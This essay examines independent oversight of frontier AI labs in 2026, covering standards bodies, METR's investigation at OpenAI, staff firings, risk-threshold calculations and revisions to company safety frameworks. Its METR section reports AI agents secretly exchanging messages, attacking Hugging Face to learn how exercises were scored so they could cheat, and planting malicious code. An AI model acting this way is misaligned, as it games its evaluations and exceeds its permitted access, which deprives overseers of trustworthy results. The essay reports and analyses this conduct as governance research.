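In a July essay, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had called for a more permanent arrangement, an American-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates US stockbrokers. By mid-September, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release, according to a CNN report summarised in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

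Such a body could do all three kinds of review by writing one set of thresholds, testing every member's models against them and inspecting whether members kept to the rules. It could also hire specialists at industry salaries, which the EU's AI Office has found difficult. A company also loses less by submitting to a test if its rivals face the same one.

FINRA's authority, however, comes from the state. American law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to join FINRA, so a broker that dislikes the rules cannot simply leave. FINRA can fine its members or expel them, which puts them out of business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees FINRA and must approve most changes to its rules. FINRA's board has more representatives of the public than of the industry.

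Without a law, an AI standards body would be more like the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members screen DNA orders while other sellers can skip the checks. A company could resign just before the body ruled against it. If the members also controlled the board, they could agree on a threshold that none of their current models reached. The public could at least compare models more easily against one industry threshold than against several company ones.

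Other executives proposed different arrangements that month. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted outside teams to have "employee-like access" to verify a company's safety practices. Elon Musk wanted the American companies and several leading Chinese ones to test each other's models before release. A rival has the skill to find a dangerous ability and a strong reason to look for it, but it also has a reason to exaggerate what it finds. The company under test would also worry about exposing its secrets.

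Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone cannot change companies' behaviour. She wants measurement standards, ways to report failed checks to the people they concern, and a duty to fix the faults. Without these, she warned, the evaluations could become "a checkbox exercise". The FRONTIER Act, now before Congress, would legally require independent audits of larger developers.

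On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, the signers promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The words "where appropriate" let each company decide when it needs outside testing. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

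### METR's six days at OpenAI

The most detailed public example of outside review in 2026 followed an accident. In July OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, some of which, by mistake, were impossible to solve. The AI agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the exercises were scored so that they could cheat.

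OpenAI brought in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. On July 29, according to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about what the agents had done and why. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the nature of the exercises had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The two sides ruled out several other subjects, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and what it planned to do about them.

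The investigators had expected to spend two days at OpenAI. They began with about 285 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. After they reported gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. After six days over three visits, they had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the board, and had spoken with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, or question the main model in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

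Reviewers who rely on files from a company need a way to tell whether any are missing. The three reviewers picked 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that the transcripts captured a little over 90 percent of the activity.

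Wijk and two colleagues had more material than a human team could have read in the time available. They gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident, and used roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to run it. The model made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. In one case, it described an agent's attempt to slip malicious code into a Hugging Face project without making clear that the agent had been deceptive. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they could not rule out that it had.

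They published the results on August 26. OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version. According to a statement at the front, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. Platformer, a technology newsletter, pointed out that OpenAI had not been required to make such details public.

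OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They admit in a footnote that they knew companies might not invite outsiders again after a serious incident, and that this affected "judgment calls" they made during drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. Readers cannot tell how much softer the text became as a result.

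For an earlier project, its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI under slightly different terms. Each company could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control.

The investigation revealed much about what the agents had done, and its account was more credible than any OpenAI could have produced itself. But the agreed scope did not allow investigators to judge whether OpenAI's safeguards or thresholds were adequate. When a company limits outsiders to factual questions, it keeps the decision about acceptable risk for itself.

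### Publishing the evidence as well as the verdict

A month later, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), Cotra argued that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies was premature because their claims are too general and imprecise for anyone to prove or disprove. She was speaking for herself and not for METR. An auditor can check a claim that 10 of 50 graduates succeeded with a model, but a claim that the model gives no "significant" help is much harder to check, because two honest auditors could look at the same trial and disagree.

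Cotra worries most about loss of control, the danger that people will become unable to correct or shut down AI systems. She thinks no company has made public claims that cover all the important questions about it, and that researchers have no settled way to measure it. Companies report scores on tests of alignment, for instance, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. She therefore wants outside investigators to work like scientists, looking for new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can.

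She expects three benefits. Companies would learn about each other's safety methods in enough detail to try them, which they find hard to do in private for legal and commercial reasons. Scientists outside the companies, who gain much less from faster progress than company staff, could join the argument about standards. Readers could also judge the reviewers. If an evaluator publishes only a favourable verdict, nobody can tell whether it investigated well or was just friendly to the company.

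Her own work shows that this is possible up to a point. The Hugging Face investigation came with a long appendix on methods, so readers can follow the reasoning. They cannot repeat the analysis, however, because the investigators did not release their code or the prompts they gave to the AI model.

The argument needs some adjustment for weapons. Investigators can describe AI agents cheating in an exercise without helping anyone cause harm, but they cannot safely publish a model's best answer about nerve agents. They could still publish the number of participants, what the comparison group was allowed to use, how experts graded the plans, and the scores. Those details would let a reader see that 10 successes against 5 could be luck.

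Publishing more evidence could also make companies less willing to give reviewers access. As long as access is voluntary, companies may stop inviting the most candid reviewers, and the METR investigators' footnote shows that they felt this pressure. A legal right of access would remove much of that pressure.

### Lessons from the credit-rating agencies

Before the 2008 financial crisis, investors relied on Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch to judge whether a bond was safe. Banks that bundled home loans into securities needed high ratings to sell them, and they paid the agencies for the ratings. A bank that expected a poor grade from one agency could go to another. Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

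Payment was only part of the problem, because the agencies' models also underestimated how far house prices could fall across the country at once. An agency with no financial conflict might have made the same mistake. A few investors studied the underlying loans themselves, concluded that the ratings were wrong and made fortunes by betting against the securities. They could do this because some of the evidence was available, which supports Cotra's case for publishing evidence.

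The table compares the agencies' position with FINRA's and with two kinds of AI reviewer.

| Reviewer | Who pays | Who chooses the reviewer | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating agency before 2008 | The bank selling the security | The bank | The bank could use another agency next time |
| External auditor under the White House accord | Presumably the AI company | The AI company | The AI company, subject to its contract |
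| METR at OpenAI | METR, with free credits from OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, by withdrawing access |
| FINRA | Its member firms, through compulsory fees | The law | Members cannot opt out while they stay in business |

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment for its assessments. It has other funding, and in August it announced commitments of about $71 million, raised over six months. The credits for the Hugging Face investigation were worth less than 1 percent of that. But METR cannot buy access to an unreleased model or a company's internal records, so it still depends on the companies' goodwill.

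AI auditors could face more pressure than the rating agencies did, because they have so few potential clients. Only six companies have signed the White House accord, so an auditor that lost one of them would lose a sixth of the market the accord creates. Mistakes would also be harder to spot. Homeowners began missing payments within a few years of the bad ratings, whereas an AI company could have lax controls for a decade without a catastrophe.

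One remedy is to have someone other than the company choose the reviewer. In 2010 Congress told the SEC to study a system in which an independent board would assign rating agencies to certain securities. The SEC completed the study in 2012 but never adopted the system. Assigning reviewers to only six AI companies would be simpler. A public body could appoint each reviewer for a term of perhaps three years, collect the fee from the company and forbid the company to end the contract early. The assessors proposed for the NSA's classified benchmark would not depend on the companies for money, but they would depend on the Pentagon.

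### The dismissals at OpenAI

In the first week of October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff members: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's inquiry into the incident. Wang was a program manager on the safety team, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

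OpenAI says it fired the three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. In a statement for NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company added that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It has not published details of what any of them did.

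The three researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, and gave no details. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni wrote that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies.

Wang's case had less to do with METR. OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The three write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, that the company had given her this access for recruiting and that its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. They write that she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

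By Korbak's account, contact with METR was part of the reason he was given. Part of the reason given to Balesni was contact with outside groups more generally. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Forlini, though its later mention of an outside evaluator suggests that it examined such contact, among other things. METR declined to comment to NPR. The public evidence does not settle who is right, because an employee can have a good reason to talk to a reviewer and still share something he should not.

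The dispute still exposes a weakness in voluntary review. Outside reviewers learn what to ask for largely by talking to the company's staff. If staff think they could lose their jobs for speaking frankly, a reviewer may never learn about relevant files, even if the company provides everything it requests. California's SB 53 protects staff who report serious dangers to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it does not clearly cover routine conversations with an outside evaluator.

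Korbak and his colleagues feared that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or limiting what auditors could see. On September 12, Sam Altman had promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. After the firings, OpenAI said it still intended to bring in the evaluators and agreed with the letter's recommendations.

One of those recommendations was to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. According to the letter, the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and OpenAI was developing its policies as the work went on. Written rules could specify which records staff may share, who approves exceptions and whom a reviewer may question without a manager present. In any future dispute, they would also let OpenAI identify the rule that an employee had broken.

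## Is a threshold a measurement or a value choice?

Clearer rules on what staff may share would help outside evaluators see a company's evidence, but two evaluators with the same evidence could still disagree about how much risk is too much. If data can settle that disagreement, the people with the best data should set the thresholds, whether they work for an AI company, the NSA or an independent laboratory. If the answer also depends on what people value, expertise alone is not enough to set a threshold, as Starr argued about nuclear power.

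One way to test whether a threshold is a measurement or a value choice is to try to calculate one and see where the data are insufficient. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) attempts this for cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research. It aims for a minimum standard that every company could share and outsiders could check.

### Turning cyber thresholds into dollars

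Google DeepMind states its cyber threshold in terms of expected harm, OpenAI describes what a model can do, and Anthropic's main policy has no cyber threshold. To compare them, Anterola and colleagues convert everything into expected harm per year. For each kind of attack, that is

N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. The harm that AI adds is this figure with the AI model minus the figure without it, summed over all kinds of attack. An uplift trial measures only the change in P. AI could also increase N, by automating attacks or drawing in new criminals, or h, by making each attack more damaging.

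In their password theft example, they assume that without AI there are 80 million attempts a year, a 10 percent success rate and $10,000 of harm per success, for a total of $80 billion. They then suppose that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview goes on general sale and leads to 16 million extra attempts, of which 12 percent succeed, adding $19.2 billion of harm. This counts only the new attempts. If the success rate for the existing 80 million also rose to 12 percent, the added harm would be $35.2 billion.

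The total over ten kinds of attack is $67.9 billion a year. A multiplier then adjusts this for how widely the company releases the model:

| Who can use the model | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone can pay to use it online | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| The same, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60, depending on the attacker | $39.3 billion |
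| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09, depending on the attacker | $0.32 billion |
| Company staff only | About 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

The researchers acknowledge that the multipliers are their own guesses. They calculate that a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of the level under general sale to reduce the added harm to $1 billion. Whether vetting customers achieves that is an empirical question, since an auditor could measure how often impostors pass the identity checks and how often users get round the safeguards.

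The dollar total is a poor guide to which models are unusually dangerous. About 73 percent of it comes from common crimes such as phishing, email fraud and ransomware attacks on small firms. The total would still be about $49.9 billion for a model that had never completed the 32-step takeover of a simulated company network used by Britain's AI Security Institute.

Anterola and colleagues therefore base their proposed threshold on the simulation instead. Extra safeguards would begin once a model could complete all 32 steps within a fixed computing budget. No model before 2026 had done so. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 at first and 6 of 10 in a later evaluation.

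The researchers require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, to prevent one lucky run from triggering the rule. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success always meets that condition. A model with a 5 percent chance of succeeding on each attempt would have a 40 percent chance of triggering the rule in 10 attempts and a 92 percent chance in 50. Whoever sets the number of attempts therefore also decides how cautious the rule is.

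### One percent of which total?

Every dollar figure in the paper depends on an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. The estimate comes from *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The centre's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* divides the total into about $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in costs to businesses and $100 billion in extra spending on defence. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

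Victims reported far smaller losses to the FBI, totaling $16.6 billion in 2024. That total rose to nearly $20.9 billion in 2025, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report as Americans lose billions* (2026).

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a new AI model increases cybercrime losses by 1 percent:

| Baseline | Yearly losses | A 1 percent rise |
|---|---|---|
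| Losses reported to the FBI, 2024 | $16.6 billion | $166 million |
| Losses reported to the FBI, 2025 | $20.9 billion | $209 million |
| Global estimate, low end | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| Global estimate, central | $500 billion | $5 billion |
| Global estimate, high end | $1 trillion | $10 billion |

If the limit is $1 billion of added harm a year, this model's harm is five times the limit by the central estimate and well under it by either FBI figure.

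The $1 billion figure comes from California and New York law, where it applies to a single incident, not a yearly total. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and use the figure only as a reference point.

Better surveys could narrow the range of estimates. The FBI's total is certainly too low for the whole world, since many victims never report the crime and the bureau hears mostly from Americans. But no survey can determine whether a company's spending on security software counts as harm, or whether California legislators should give a loss in Nigeria the same weight as one in California.

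Data on AI's share of the losses are only starting to appear. In its report for 2025, the FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time. Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026) puts the total at 22,364 complaints, with losses of almost $893 million. Some of those frauds would have happened without AI, and some victims of AI-assisted fraud will not have known that AI was involved. The count also predates Mythos Preview, so it cannot confirm or refute the $67.9 billion estimate.

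### What data could settle

The same division between facts and values runs through the whole calculation:

| Input | Evidence that would help | What people would still have to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Victim surveys, police and intelligence records | Which kinds of attack to include |
| Chance of success | Tests on simulated networks, records of real break-ins | What to do when a result is inconclusive |
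| Harm per success | Insurance claims, repair bills | Whose losses count, and how to compare money with injury and death |
| Release multiplier | Audits of identity checks and safeguards | How much proof to demand from the company |
| Total harm | All of the above | Whether one disaster is worse than many small losses that add up to the same amount |
| The limit | Limits in other industries, estimates of AI's benefits | How much harm to accept in return for those benefits |

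Many of the factual inputs are still weak. Anterola and colleagues estimated the chance that an AI-assisted attack on a large company succeeds in two ways. A simulation gave 60 percent, and multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack gave 8.4 percent. They used the 60 percent figure in their total for losses and left the sevenfold gap as an open question. They also chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack to make the losses add up to $500 billion, so the total does not independently confirm that estimate.

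Researchers can correct mistakes like these because cybercriminals leave records. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) made a similar calculation for one ransomware scenario. They assumed 10 gangs, 200 attacks per gang each year, a 6.4 percent success rate and $800,000 of harm per success, for a total of about $102 million a year. As a check, they calculated that each member of a ten-person gang would take in about $210,000 a year before costs, which seemed plausible. If that income had come out at $20 million, they would have known something was wrong.

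### Rare disasters and common losses

Even with perfect data, adding up expected harm involves a value choice, because it means treating one $10 billion disaster and a million $10,000 thefts as equally bad.

Some regulators give extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. The Dutch nuclear regulator accepts a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 of an accident that kills 10 people, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung report in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). If it cared only about expected deaths, it would accept a chance of 1 in 10 million of an accident that kills 1,000. Its actual limit is 100 times stricter, at 1 in a billion. Solomon and Nelson would have objected to the extra weight.

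For AI, the choice affects which threats get attention. Officials who followed the expected-harm total would concentrate on phishing and email fraud, while those who gave disasters more weight might worry more about computer worms, which spread between machines without anyone clicking on anything. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* concludes that if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers build the necessary tools, worms that damage data would plausibly add billions of dollars of harm a year. That figure is an average, and much of the damage could come in a single very bad year.

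Comparing deaths with money is harder still. California sets two limits: 50 deaths or serious injuries, and $1 billion in damage. If harms at these limits are equally bad, each death or serious injury is equivalent to $20 million in damage. The legislature may not have intended this comparison.

### Where the limit goes

Koessler and colleagues suggested that a company or regulator first set a risk threshold, the amount of harm it would accept. It would then map the routes from a model's abilities to that harm and find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level would become the capability threshold. Companies would rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are much easier to test than risk thresholds. The researchers wanted risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them, because estimates of AI risk were so unreliable.

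This procedure starts with the value choice. A company that sets a capability threshold without this step still makes that choice, but implicitly. For example, if it lets its model double an attacker's chance of success, it has accepted some extra risk of an attack each year, even if nobody there has calculated it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that risk thresholds in company frameworks were often implicit and that clear methods for defining acceptable risk were lacking.

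One way to set a limit for AI is to copy one from another industry, which is how Koessler and colleagues found most regulators had set theirs. But for accidents that kill 1,000 people, the yearly chance that regulators accept ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country. Some of that difference may reflect how useful each activity is or how much safety costs, but someone still had to decide how much those things mattered.

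Benefits matter because almost any useful technology also helps criminals. The forum post *is cybercrime really costing trillions per year* points out that if cybercrime costs over $1 trillion a year, anything that makes attackers 1 percent more productive causes more than $10 billion of harm a year. It then asks whether that means banning meaningful improvements to software. Hardly anyone would want that, so the rule cannot consider only harm.

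Anterola and colleagues did not count AI's help to defenders in their $67.9 billion total. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the added harm from common crimes, the total would fall to about $30.7 billion. Researchers could measure how much harm defensive AI prevents, but how much extra fraud to accept in exchange for a faster cure for a disease is a value choice.

In some cases the choice of baseline makes no difference. The $67.9 billion estimate amounts to a rise of nearly 14 percent in cybercrime. The same percentage rise in the FBI's 2024 total would be about $2.3 billion, which is still more than $1 billion. But even $67.9 billion is below the "hundreds of billions" in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Here, whether the harm crosses the threshold depends much more on where the threshold is set than on the data.

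Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues draw a similar distinction in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). They list three unsolved problems in setting criteria for AI risk and suggest who should work on each. They name affected members of the public for only one of these problems, how to define acceptable risk.

### Measuring what nobody can observe

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, examined the first version of Anthropic's policy as if it were a measuring instrument. Nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly, so a company infers it from test scores and attempts to misuse the model. Kasirzadeh asked whether the results reflect the real risk, which social scientists call validity, and whether different assessors would get the same results, which they call reliability.

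Measuring something accurately doesn't settle where the limit should be. A speed camera can measure a car's speed accurately, but someone still has to decide whether the limit is 20 or 30 miles an hour. Anthropic's first policy gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh found no rigorous justification for these figures and wrote that such numbers raise questions of "authority and power in defining the value of human life". She also warned that a company could argue for a higher death-toll threshold to place its model in a lower risk class. Anthropic's current policy gives no figure, which leaves outsiders with less to challenge.

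She also pointed out that several models could each be acceptable but dangerous together. If ten companies each released a model that added $900 million of harm a year, every model would be under a $1 billion limit, but the total would be $9 billion. Whether the limit applies to a model, a company or the whole industry is another choice that can't be settled by testing.

### Why biology has no number

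Anterola and colleagues planned to calculate expected deaths from biological attacks in the same way, but found too little evidence. For cybercrime, N, P and h all rest partly on observed events. For sophisticated biological attacks by small groups, the number of attempts is close to zero, nobody has seen one succeed from start to finish, and the death toll is hypothetical. Experts can estimate each figure but can't check their estimates against real attacks.

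The available tests cover only part of the route to an attack. The researchers divide it into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. AI models already score near the maximum on tests of planning, but the main obstacles are thought to be obtaining materials, laboratory skill and delivery. If an attacker has a 50 percent chance of making a good plan and a 1 percent chance of carrying it out, perfect planning help would raise the overall chance of success only from 0.5 to 1 percent. Anterola and colleagues warn that automated laboratories and specialised biology software are weakening the practical obstacles, so this protection may not last.

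Anthropic's trials come closest to covering the whole route. In one series, participants who used Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. The ratio for Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just below the 2.0 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, to be slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so the differences could be due to chance.

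The paper describes a threshold for later use instead of giving a number. Experts would estimate how much AI helps at each stage, and thousands of computer simulations would combine their estimates. The threshold would be crossed if the chance of a successful attack at least roughly doubled at the 90th percentile (the most worrying tenth of the simulations). Using the 50th percentile would allow more models through. The simulations cannot determine which percentile is right, because that depends on how people weigh a missed danger against a false alarm.

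### Five times the usual rate of progress

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues based their threshold on the rate of AI progress rather than an estimate of harm, because automating this research has no precedent and could make many different dangers worse. Under their proposal, a company would cross the threshold if its models improved at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months.

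They derived this from the companies' policies. OpenAI's threshold refers to progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months. Anthropic's refers to a doubling of the rate, which the researchers take to mean over a year. Three months at five times the usual rate produces one extra year of progress, because (5 − 1) × ¼ = 1. A year at double the rate does the same, because (2 − 1) × 1 = 1. Google DeepMind's wording is vague enough to fit either.

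The researchers tested the rule on Mythos Preview, using a score that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's best score had risen 16 points in 134 days, a rate of about 43.6 points a year. The earlier trend was 16.4 points a year, so progress was about 2.7 times as fast, well short of five times.

Anyone with the scores can repeat that calculation, which makes this threshold the most objective of the three. But the multiple of five came from what the companies had already accepted, not from evidence that progress at four times the trend is safe. If all three companies had written "ten times" into their policies, the same method would have produced a multiple of ten.

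### What this means for who decides

Companies are well placed to estimate how much a model raises an attacker's chance of success. The Frontier Model Forum argues that countries broadly agree on which risks are extreme, but that does little to show that companies are also well placed to decide how much risk is acceptable. Two people who both dread a pandemic can still disagree about whether to accept a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of one in exchange for faster medical research.

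This supports the case for a public decision. But nobody could check whether a model met a limit on deaths from biological attacks, so a citizens' panel would do better to decide how cautious to be, for example by choosing between the 50th and the 90th percentile.

Security agencies may know best how many people will attempt an attack, but their reasons for secrecy do not apply to the value choices behind a threshold. Officials could safely reveal whether they count losses outside the United States and how much yearly damage they consider tolerable.

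Legislators in California and New York have made some of these choices, but they left each company to decide how likely a catastrophe must be before it counts.

Someone has to make these choices before independent reviewers start work. In the example of the 1 percent rise, an auditor who used the FBI's total would pass the model, while one who used the global estimate would fail it, and neither would have made a mistake.

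## Do commercial interests change the categories?

A company that chooses its own thresholds can change them, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all done so. Some revisions added to their lists of dangers and others removed items. The companies say they revise their frameworks as they learn more about their models and how to test them. Critics suspect that the companies loosen a rule when it might delay a product.

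### What learning and pressure would look like

Both explanations predict that frameworks will change, but they differ on when the changes will come, which direction they will take and what reasons companies will give.

| | If the company is learning | If it is under commercial pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | After a test, an accident or new research | Shortly before a rule would delay a product, or after a rival's launch |
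| Direction | Some rules get stricter and others looser | Costly rules get looser, and new ones are cheap to follow |
| Stated reasons | Specific findings that outsiders could check | General appeals to flexibility or to what rivals do, or no reason |

Stated reasons are the weakest of these clues, because a company that loosened a rule for money would still prefer to give a scientific reason. The timing of a revision is also weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic announced about seven major models between February and November 2026, roughly one every six weeks. If the launches had been evenly spaced, a revision on a random date would have had a 50% chance of falling in the three weeks before a launch.

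### The revisions since October 2024

The table lists the main changes to the three companies' frameworks. Most of the Anthropic entries come from the changelog in Anthropic's current policy. The OpenAI entry may be incomplete, because Mowshowitz warns in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI's own list of changes leaves some out.

| Date | Framework | Added or made stricter | Removed or loosened |
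|---|---|---|---|
| October 15, 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | A threshold for AI research | Full tests every six months instead of three; weaker safeguards allowed if a rival lacks them |
| March 31, 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | A threshold for help to state weapons programmes | The promise to have tests for the next safety level ready by the time a model reached the current one |
| April 15, 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Research on models that copy themselves or hide their abilities | Persuasion as a tracked category; weaker safeguards allowed if a rival releases a high-risk model without them |
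| May 14, 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | – | Protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | Harmful manipulation | – |
| February 24, 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Sabotage by AI systems; regular Risk Reports | The unilateral pause; the undecided cyber category; nuclear and radiological weapons |
| April 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 and 3.2 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust may request outside reviews | – |
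| May 26, 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 | – | A narrower threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| July 8, 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | A duty to disclose when it has redacted a Risk Report | AI progress that is steady or slowing cannot trigger the "dramatic acceleration" test |

Version 3.4 was still Anthropic's current policy on December 2, 2026.

Companies have both tightened and loosened their policies, as the learning explanation predicts. But most of what they added was easy to adopt at the time. A new category requires little work until a model approaches its threshold, and Risk Reports take staff time but don't delay a launch. The rules that companies removed or loosened were more often ones that could have delayed a model or required expensive security.

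Nuclear and radiological weapons are an exception. OpenAI moved them to its research list in 2025, and Anthropic dropped them from its main policy in 2026. Few customers would pay more for a model that can discuss bomb design, so it is hard to see what either company gained commercially. They may have concluded that a chatbot adds little to the risk because the hard part of making these weapons is getting the material.

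### Loosening a rule just before it applies

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025. It was the company's first model to need AI Safety Level 3 protections, a stricter set of safeguards, because evaluators had found that it might help novices make biological weapons. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a forum post written that day, accused the company of retreating from its promises.

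The dates support the accusation. Anthropic had promised in its original policy that tests for Level 4 would be ready by the time a model reached Level 3. It dropped that promise in version 2.1 of the policy, 52 days before the launch, and loosened the Level 3 security standard in version 2.2, eight days before the launch.

Anthropic did give a specific reason for the second change. It argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, that they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak than through theft, and that only a few employees could steal it anyway. But a single thief could post a copy online for everyone. Outsiders can still examine the argument and disagree with it, as the learning explanation predicts, although the timing fits commercial pressure better.

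An earlier change is just as hard to classify. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it extended the time allowed between rounds from three months to six. It said the old schedule had forced staff to run frequent tests when they could have been improving them. That is a believable lesson from experience, but the longer interval also made compliance easier.

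The May 2026 change to the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons also fits both explanations. Anthropic had admitted in April that the old wording, read literally, covered models it was never meant to include. But the narrower wording took effect within about two weeks of Fable 5's launch, and under the old wording Anthropic might have had to say that Fable 5 had crossed the threshold.

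### Persuasion out, manipulation in

OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion when the company stopped testing specifically for it, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that, under the old framework, OpenAI had said it would not release a model that posed more than a medium risk. A higher rating for persuasion could therefore have delayed a launch, unless safeguards brought it back down. OpenAI released two new models, o3 and o4-mini, the day after it changed the framework.

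OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its new criteria for severe harm, and that other rules, such as its ban on using its tools for political campaigning, would deal with it. That position is coherent, but OpenAI presented no new evidence that persuasive models were less dangerous than it had thought. Once the tests stopped, outsiders also had no later scores to compare.

OpenAI's clause about rivals is easier to explain, because it is explicitly about competition and no test result could have prompted it. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment and satisfy itself that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. These conditions limit the damage the clause could do.

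Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own. Both companies had access to much the same research, so the research does not easily explain why they moved in opposite directions. They may have weighed the evidence differently, but the law is a simpler explanation. Google had signed the European Union's code of practice, which requires companies to assess harmful manipulation. OpenAI signed too, but kept its legal duties separate from its main framework.

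Legal duties may also explain part of Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, since its compliance framework covers the cyber, nuclear and radiological threats that its main policy leaves out. As laws begin to require companies to cover certain categories, a company can drop them from its voluntary list and still test for them, so a reader who looked only at that list would overestimate how much the company had cut back.

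### Anthropic's version 3.0

Until February 2026, Anthropic publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its policy removed that commitment. The company still says it may pause, and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer, but it no longer promises to pause regardless of what its rivals do.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite:

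- The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial, and more powerful models were out by the time the results arrived.
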